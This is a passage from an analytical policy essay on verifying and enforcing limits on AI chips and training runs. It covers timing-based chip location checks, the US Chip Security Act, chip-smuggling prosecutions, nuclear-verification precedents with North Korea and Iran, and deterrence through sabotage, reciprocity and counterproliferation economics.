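distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km

The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 kilometres, and cables rarely run in a straight line. The chip and the network equipment also take time to process the message. But a verifier who wants certainty should use 1,500 kilometres, because the chip's owner might build a faster radio link.

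Whether 1,500 kilometres is precise enough depends on where the server is. The nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. The Chinese border is about 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so a server there would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds to rule out China.

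An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. A smuggled chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, can't reply to a server in Singapore in less than 25 milliseconds. A fast enough reply therefore proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because a poor connection may also delay the reply of a chip that hasn't been smuggled.

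The guarantee also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted it could put it into a computer in Singapore, which would answer in place of the missing chip. Disconnecting the chip from the internet would be simpler. The server would then receive no reply, which would indicate a problem but not the chip's location.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges the timing method harder to fake than GPS and good enough for enforcing export controls, although it is much less precise than GPS. The paper also finds that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap. This version could be installed on existing chips, at least those whose owners agree to it.

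### What CSET found

CSET compared five ways of checking where a chip is: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes the timing method. It judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria; the others were not secure enough. Inspections by mail, which resemble Shavit's proposal to send sampled chips to a neutral site, show that the owner still has a chip but not where it was before it was mailed.

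The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up an alarm. According to Feldgoise, the timing method has serious limitations. It can supply leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading it, but no one can know how much smuggling it would deter.

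Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* objects that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location reveals little by itself. A chip in Singapore could serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by someone with ties to China. CSET's and IAPS's findings weaken the first objection, since occasional checks need much less infrastructure than continuous tracking. The second is stronger, because even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese developer using chips in a permitted country over the internet.

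### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks by law. The industry has publicly opposed the bill, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips. His account is reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

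Nvidia did not confirm this, but in December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. This makes Foster's account more plausible, although a tool for cooperative customers doesn't have to resist tampering by smugglers.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a choice of mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

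- Within one year of enactment, exported chips must have a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. On-site audits would qualify, as would timed signals.
- Within the same year, the department must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or shows signs of tampering.
- Within two years, the department must assess stronger mechanisms. It may then take up to two more years to require them.

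The 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism and one year for the assessment. Under the longer deadlines, a law enacted in December 2026 could leave chips without the stronger mechanisms until December 2030. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends checks that governments could introduce in about a year, so the deadline for the basic mechanism seems achievable. But the basic mechanism applies to chips when someone exports or transfers them, so chips already hidden in China would stay outside the system.

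Rehman also criticises the audits for being "periodic" rather than random, because a smuggler with advance notice can rearrange the evidence. Prosecutors say the defendants in the largest smuggling case did this, using dummy servers to get through audits and inspections. A dummy without the chip's secret key could not have passed a timing check.

Congress is close to passing some version of the bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its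 final vote.

The act would help BIS detect smuggling, but it would not stop a smuggled chip from working. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would check the licence before the chip could connect. This would be closer to the expiring chip licences described earlier.

### Three cases from shipment to court

Proving that someone smuggled chips is easier than proving what a cluster was used to train. Prosecutors have to show that someone knowingly sent controlled hardware to a forbidden destination without a licence, and they can establish much of this from ordinary business records.

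In the case against ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, a 2023 invoice to the server maker Super Micro listed an order worth more than $28.4 million for a customer in Singapore. According to Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports As California Duo Accused of Smuggling Nvidia GPUs*, an American official later found that no such company existed at the stated address. The money had come from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million in early 2024. Agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025, and the Department of Justice accused them of illegally exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

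In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The same prosecutors' office announced both the ALX arrests and this sentence, so the defendant may be Geng or Yang. The sentence is about a twentieth of the maximum they faced.

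Alan Hao Hsu's case moved faster. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s from the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China to pay for the scheme. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, five months after the scheme ended. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at his sentencing, which was set for February 2026. The company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain.

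The wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against two other men. Workers for one of them allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. Investigators seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. That is nearly a third of the $160 million, which includes attempted purchases. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* reports that Hsu's company actually paid $53 million. Because the Justice Department's seizure figure combines hardware and cash, we can't tell from it how many chips investigators recovered. The department says that chips did reach China and Hong Kong.

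In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others connected to the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with the investigation. According to Converge Digest, prosecutors allege in the indictment that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

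The indictment came ten months after those shipments. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case, and Liaw pleaded not guilty in April. On 8 December 2026, 19 months after the spring 2025 shipments, prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao. They also alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

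At $30,000 a chip, $510 million would buy 17,000 H100s. If that many chips reached China and ran at 40 per cent of full speed, they would have performed 10^26 operations in about 170 days, well before the indictment. The true number of chips may be lower, since part of a server's price pays for other components and newer chips cost more, but newer chips are also faster.

### The chance and speed of punishment

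In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with using a fake estate agency, Janford Realtor, to smuggle chips worth nearly $3.9 million. The first two exports took 400 older A100 chips to China by January 2025, but law enforcement stopped the next two, according to The Edge Singapore. In California, agents arrested Greg Lui on 1 October 2026 for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer servers* (2026) dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024.

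| Case | Value in the charges | Shipments or orders | First arrest, charge or plea | What happened to the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Order in 2023 | August 2025 | Declared buyer did not exist at its address |
| Hao Global | $160 million, including attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | October 2025 | Some reached China, some may be among the goods seized |
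| Janford Realtor | $3.9 million | October 2024 to January 2025 | November 2025 | 400 chips reached China, two later exports failed |
| Super Micro employees and associates | $2.5 billion, with at least $510 million diverted in weeks | 2024 and 2025 | March 2026 | Allegedly in China |
| Greg Lui | Over $300 million | 2023 and 2024 | October 2026 | Allegedly sold to the Chinese government |

The delay between the last known shipment and the first arrest, charge or plea ranges from five months in Hsu's case to at least 21 months in Lui's. Even the shortest delay is five times as long as the 30-day training run in the worked example, and sentencing can take much longer. Finding a smuggling ring late is still useful because investigators can stop its next shipment, as they did in Florida.

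The chance of punishment is harder to estimate. Faisal's total of $974 million covers the last four cases in the table and counts only $510 million for Super Micro. At $30,000 each, 450,000 smuggled chips would be worth $13.5 billion, so those charges cover about 7 per cent of the estimated trade. Counting the full $2.5 billion for Super Micro raises the share to about 22 per cent. The range is very rough because the cases cover slightly different years and the charges include whole servers and failed purchases. New indictments for old shipments would raise the share.

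If these shares were a smuggler's chance of punishment, the deterrence model would require a penalty of roughly 5 to 14 times the gain. Hao Global's maximum fine of twice its gross gain is far below that. Prison may deter individuals more. Taiwan is adopting it too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Once Taiwan's new controls on AI servers take effect, smugglers there will face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500 (about the price of three H100s), or both.

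The chance of punishment could be lower than the range suggests, since some defendants may escape trial or win acquittal. One sentence of a year and a day is too little evidence to predict what judges will do in cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The prosecutions also don't show how many people they deterred from smuggling. Most of the Chinese buyers are beyond the reach of American courts and can keep using the chips after the smugglers have gone to prison.

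## Why detection after the fact depends on enforcement

American prosecutors have caught several chip-smuggling rings, but many of the chips stayed in China. A regulator who discovers a forbidden training run after it ends has a similar problem, because the model already exists and its owner can copy and use it. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime which detects a run only after the owner has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The discovery protects other people only if the fear of being discovered kept some developers from starting, or if someone responds in a way that limits the harm.

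### Iklé's question

In 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about instruments that could detect a secret explosion. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the research institute RAND, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961. Its central claim was that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

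Iklé considered the possible reactions to a detected violation and found most of them weak. The international public soon forgets a violation. Sanctions affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured state may drop them because it cares more about other policies than about a violation it can no longer reverse.

The injured state could also take military measures that restore the balance as it was before the treaty. But a violator that expects nothing worse has little to lose by cheating. Even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, it gains one time in ten and otherwise ends up back where it started. Iklé concluded that the injured state must be visibly prepared to go further, by spending more on its own defence and risking a new arms race, so that the violator expects to end up worse off.

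With AI, even restoring the balance may be the wrong aim. A country can respond to a rival's forbidden training run by training a comparable model, just as it can respond to a secret nuclear test by testing a weapon of its own. This helps if the rule was meant to keep the two rivals level. If the rule was meant to prevent a dangerous kind of model from existing, the response adds a second dangerous model.

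### What a late finding can still change

A government can quickly take a finished model out of use, provided that the owner obeys its laws and hasn't released the weights. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Because the order was hard to apply selectively, Anthropic suspended access for all customers.

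Nobody can do this to a model whose weights are public. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

Copying a model also costs much less than serving it to millions of people, which takes a great many chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments with enough control over the chips that run models could allow only verified models to operate at large scale. A violator could then lose much of the commercial value of its copies even if it kept them. Scher and colleagues agree that such controls would become necessary once someone had trained a dangerous model, but expect them to be more invasive than controls on training. Limiting large-scale use would also come too late if a single copy could do the damage, for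 instance by helping to plan a large cyberattack.

The case for stopping training runs early is strongest for models that can do harm quickly or from a few machines, and weaker for a commercial model that earns its money over a year or two from known data centres. The commercial model could be stopped after training, but someone would still have to order its withdrawal or control the chips it runs on.

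### Hidden cheating and open breakout

Shavit's inspection scheme assumes that violations will have consequences. It is designed for a covert adversary, which cheats only if it can still appear compliant. The inspected party has reason to behave this way only if looking guilty would leave it worse off. A company can be prosecuted, but a state may face nothing worse than losing the benefits of the agreement, and the scheme can't make those benefits large enough to deter cheating.

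A prover may also want to stay hidden only until the model is finished. In the worked example, monthly inspections have a 90 per cent chance of exposing the run within 30 days of its end. That is a serious threat to a company that expects prosecution, but a state that intends to announce its model anyway can ignore it. Inspecting for smaller runs allows earlier detection, but this helps only if someone can then halt the training.

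In a breakout, the prover breaks the agreement openly, so detection is immediate but almost useless by itself. If the prover in the worked example puts all its chips on the forbidden run, other states have less than 12 days to respond. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an accused state has five days to explain itself, and it must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the governing council's call for an inspection. Those periods total six days, not counting the time the council needs to reach a consensus. With the same chips, a run at the draft's much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP would finish in less than three hours.

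A state could also leave lawfully. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A government that wants to race would have little reason to comply with that part. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards they left out of the draft, including switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chip licences that lapse without foreign approval, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate the hardware. These safeguards set the response in advance because a breakout leaves too little time to organise one.

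### North Korea, from finding to bomb

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had done so more than once and might have more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images also pointed to two undeclared waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, less than a year after the first inspections, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance.

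The UN Security Council responded in May with a resolution that urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The United States threatened sanctions while it negotiated. In October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci believed that sanctions had been instrumental in North Korea's decision.

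The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the board's finding. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Scher and colleagues note that these consequences were not enough to stop North Korea.

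Detection was fast in this case, and the response probably delayed the bomb by several years. But no government was willing to accept the consequences of preventing it altogether, which might have included a war on the Korean peninsula.

### Iran, from Natanz to the strikes of 2025

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited it the following year, and in September 2005 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the plant became public.

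Other states also used sabotage. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together and that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from most sanctions. After the United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade.

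On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later, bombing sites that included the underground plant at Fordow. UN sanctions returned in September, after France, Germany and the United Kingdom declared Iran in serious breach of the 2015 agreement.

The strikes and sanctions did not end the dispute. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The bombing damaged the plants but left inspectors knowing less about the uranium. War on the Rocks, the defence magazine that published Daley's article, has since covered an American war with Iran and a suspension of US sanctions on Iranian oil.

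Iran still had no known nuclear weapon in June 2025, almost 23 years after Natanz was exposed. Sanctions, sabotage, diplomacy and Iran's own decisions may all have contributed, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much each mattered.

### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Both cases favour enforcement more than a finished training run would. Inspectors found evidence years before either country could have tested a weapon, so a weapon could still be prevented, whereas a training run can take a month. Inspectors can also weigh enriched uranium, and aircraft can sometimes destroy it, while a model's owner can send copies of the weights anywhere. The IAEA's current trouble with 440 kilograms of uranium would therefore be far worse with model weights.

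In other ways, AI gives the responding states an advantage. A nuclear weapon remains useful for decades, but a model may be out of date within a year, so a violator needs new chips to keep training and stay ahead. Most advanced chips come from one company in Taiwan, and North Korea could not make an Nvidia chip domestically the way it could produce plutonium from its own reactor and uranium.

North Korea and Iran are also two of the hardest cases in the history of arms control. Roberts points out that many states have complied with many treaties, and that gaining compliance from willing states is a different task from gaining it from unwilling ones. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how often detection deters, though they do show that a determined government can accept years of sanctions and continue its program.

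### Sanctions, chip cut-offs and catching up

Sanctions have improved since Iklé wrote about them. Roberts writes that international bodies have made joint sanctions easier and that governments have learned to target individual companies. Joint action remains difficult when a violation threatens some countries more than others. In the 1990s, Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

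The most likely violators of an AI agreement would also be much harder to sanction than North Korea. The United States and China are major trading partners, and either can veto a Security Council resolution. A government might well decide, as Iklé predicted, that its wider relations with the violator matter more than a training run that is already over. Daley wants states to agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as closer inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. Agreeing in advance saves time after a violation and makes inaction more awkward. A smaller consequence may also be more credible than one that would badly hurt the country imposing it.

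Cutting off a violator's chip supply does nothing about the model it has already finished, but it limits the next one. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year while the violator's stood still, the violator's share would fall to 30 per cent of its former level after one year and 9 per cent after two. That would be a heavy penalty for a state that wants to lead in AI, but only while it can't make good chips itself. The Lawfare article argues that American efforts to deny China technology may have sped up China's development of cheap, self-sufficient AI, though nobody can observe what Chinese firms would have built without the restrictions. A government that has already lost access to foreign chips also has less to fear from a threat to cut them off.

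The injured states could also leave the agreement and train their own models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a single large run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The cost of matching a given model falls quickly, so smaller states can eventually match the violator's old model, but by then the violator may have a better one. Only a few countries could threaten to catch up quickly. Their threat may be an effective deterrent, because a violator gains little from a lead that lasts a few months.

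### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that needs neither a treaty nor a court. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. Each government knows this, so none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and proposing ways to keep it stable, and that they aren't advocating attacks.

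A successful attack would punish violators and also take away what they hoped to gain. But it faces the same deadline as any other attempt to interrupt a run.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a regime in which states sabotage each other's AI projects as a possible default if they reach no agreement. The methods would range from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories. Precedents cited in the paper include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The paper concludes that the regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could sabotage them.

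A government may struggle to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one, and so may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Verification would therefore help keep the threat of attack stable, even without a treaty that limits training.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down rather than speed up a race, but objects that it depends on a threat of military escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat physical attacks as a last resort, after covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* replies that these milder methods may stop working, because better surveillance and security could make AI projects very hard to sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. This seems a serious problem for the proposal, since a government may wrongly doubt that a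 nuclear-armed rival would bomb its data centres.

Covert sabotage also has a weakness as a deterrent, because a government that thinks it has had an accident will try again. The people behind Stuxnet wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. This protected the operation, but to deter anyone, an attacker has to let the target know it was sabotaged, which makes retaliation more likely.

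Scher and colleagues try to reduce this danger by writing the threat into their draft agreement. A member could sabotage, seize or destroy hardware to prevent superintelligence, but should normally try measures such as sanctions first. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the governing council would review the action. Such rules might prevent a misunderstanding between members, but they offer much less protection when the target has left the agreement, because it may no longer feel bound by its promise not to retaliate.

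### What detection achieves without a central enforcer

Detection can also help when nobody punishes the violator. Many governments might be willing to limit their own training runs if they knew their rivals were doing the same. For them, regular evidence of compliance removes a reason to cheat. Daley describes an agreement between the United States and China that only requires each side to declare large runs in advance and doesn't cap training. Both could continue to develop AI, with less risk of being surprised.

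A warning also gives others time to defend themselves. If a government learns that a rival has trained a model unusually good at finding software flaws, it can patch its most important systems before an attack. A warning is useful even after training, provided it arrives before the attack and includes enough detail about the model's abilities. Defenders could not work out which systems to repair from a report that a training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

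States can also enforce a rule on each other by reciprocity, with each one keeping it only as long as the other does. Harack and colleagues explain this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. Each side does best in any one round by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Suppose that cooperation ends for good once someone discovers a violation. A state then does better by keeping the rule when:

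δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

- R is a state's monthly benefit when both sides keep the rule.
- T is its monthly benefit while it cheats unnoticed.
- P is its monthly benefit once neither side keeps the rule.
- k is the number of months before the other side discovers the cheating.
- δ is how much the state values a benefit next month compared with the same benefit now.

If R is 3, T is 5 and P is 1, the right-hand side is one half. If discovery takes one month, the state keeps the rule as long as it values next month at least half as much as this one. If discovery takes a year, it has to value next month at least 94 per cent as much. Quick detection therefore lets even fairly impatient governments cooperate without a court or world police force.

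Even with reciprocity, the violator loses only if the other side responds by ending its cooperation. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that states need both verification and enforcement. The model also assumes that the violator will want cooperation in later months. If one forbidden run gave a state a lasting advantage, P could be as high as R for that state. The right-hand side would then equal 1, and no realistic amount of patience would be enough. It is speculative whether AI could provide such an advantage, partly because the leading state would still have to fear nuclear retaliation.

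Violators may face other consequences too. Andrew Blandford, a lawyer, argues that breaking a security agreement signals a dangerous lack of restraint. He finds that other states have historically reacted by forming hostile alliances, arming themselves and refusing informal cooperation. These reactions don't require an international body to agree on a penalty, but they take time to develop and matter less to a government that is already isolated.

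Detection after the fact is most useful between states that expect to deal with each other for years and would lose something valuable if cooperation ended. It offers the least protection against a state that expects one training run to decide the contest.

### When more actors can afford a violation

Reciprocity and threats of sabotage are easiest to imagine between two or three large powers. Sytsma's RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), models what happens as more actors become able to acquire a dangerous capability. Each actor compares the capability's value with the cost of obtaining it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, that cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Even if governments change nothing, the controls weaken as more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the cost of enforcement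 may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain.

The table illustrates the effect with some invented numbers. The run in the worked example costs about $56 million. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and the table's first assumption is that the cost falls at the same rate. The other assumptions are that 10 actors are able and tempted to attempt the run at the start, that their number doubles every year, that monitoring each actor costs $5 million a year, and that each actor has a 2 per cent chance of violating the rule in any year.

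| Years from now | Cost of the run | Potential violators | Yearly cost of monitoring | Chance of at least one violation that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $56 million | 10 | $50 million | 18% |
| 1 | $19 million | 20 | $100 million | 33% |
| 2 | $6 million | 40 | $200 million | 55% |
| 3 | $2 million | 80 | $400 million | 80% |

Deterrence works as well on each actor in the last row as in the first, but by the last row a violation is likely. With a budget of $200 million, the regime can monitor everyone for two years. Halving the cost of monitoring each actor would add only one year. Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Tracking chips from the factory may be one such method, because a few plants make the chips no matter how many people buy them.

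Export controls and limits on cloud access can raise the cost of acquiring a capability, but Sytsma expects them to delay its spread for only a limited time. In the example, tripling the cost of the run would delay the spread by one year, and raising it tenfold would delay it by about two.

Actors who become able to train dangerous models as the compute needed falls may also be harder to punish. A state has trade and alliances to lose, and a large company has assets. A criminal group that can train a dangerous model for $2 million may have none of these, and its rivals can't credibly threaten to respond in kind. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as violations require less compute, even where inspectors can still monitor every known chip.

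Sytsma advises governments to use the time gained from controls to prepare for the models to spread. Governments can strengthen defences and control the other things someone needs to turn an AI capability into harm. These may remain scarce for longer, and for a biological weapon they might include particular materials and laboratory equipment. A government could restrict them without knowing who had trained the model.
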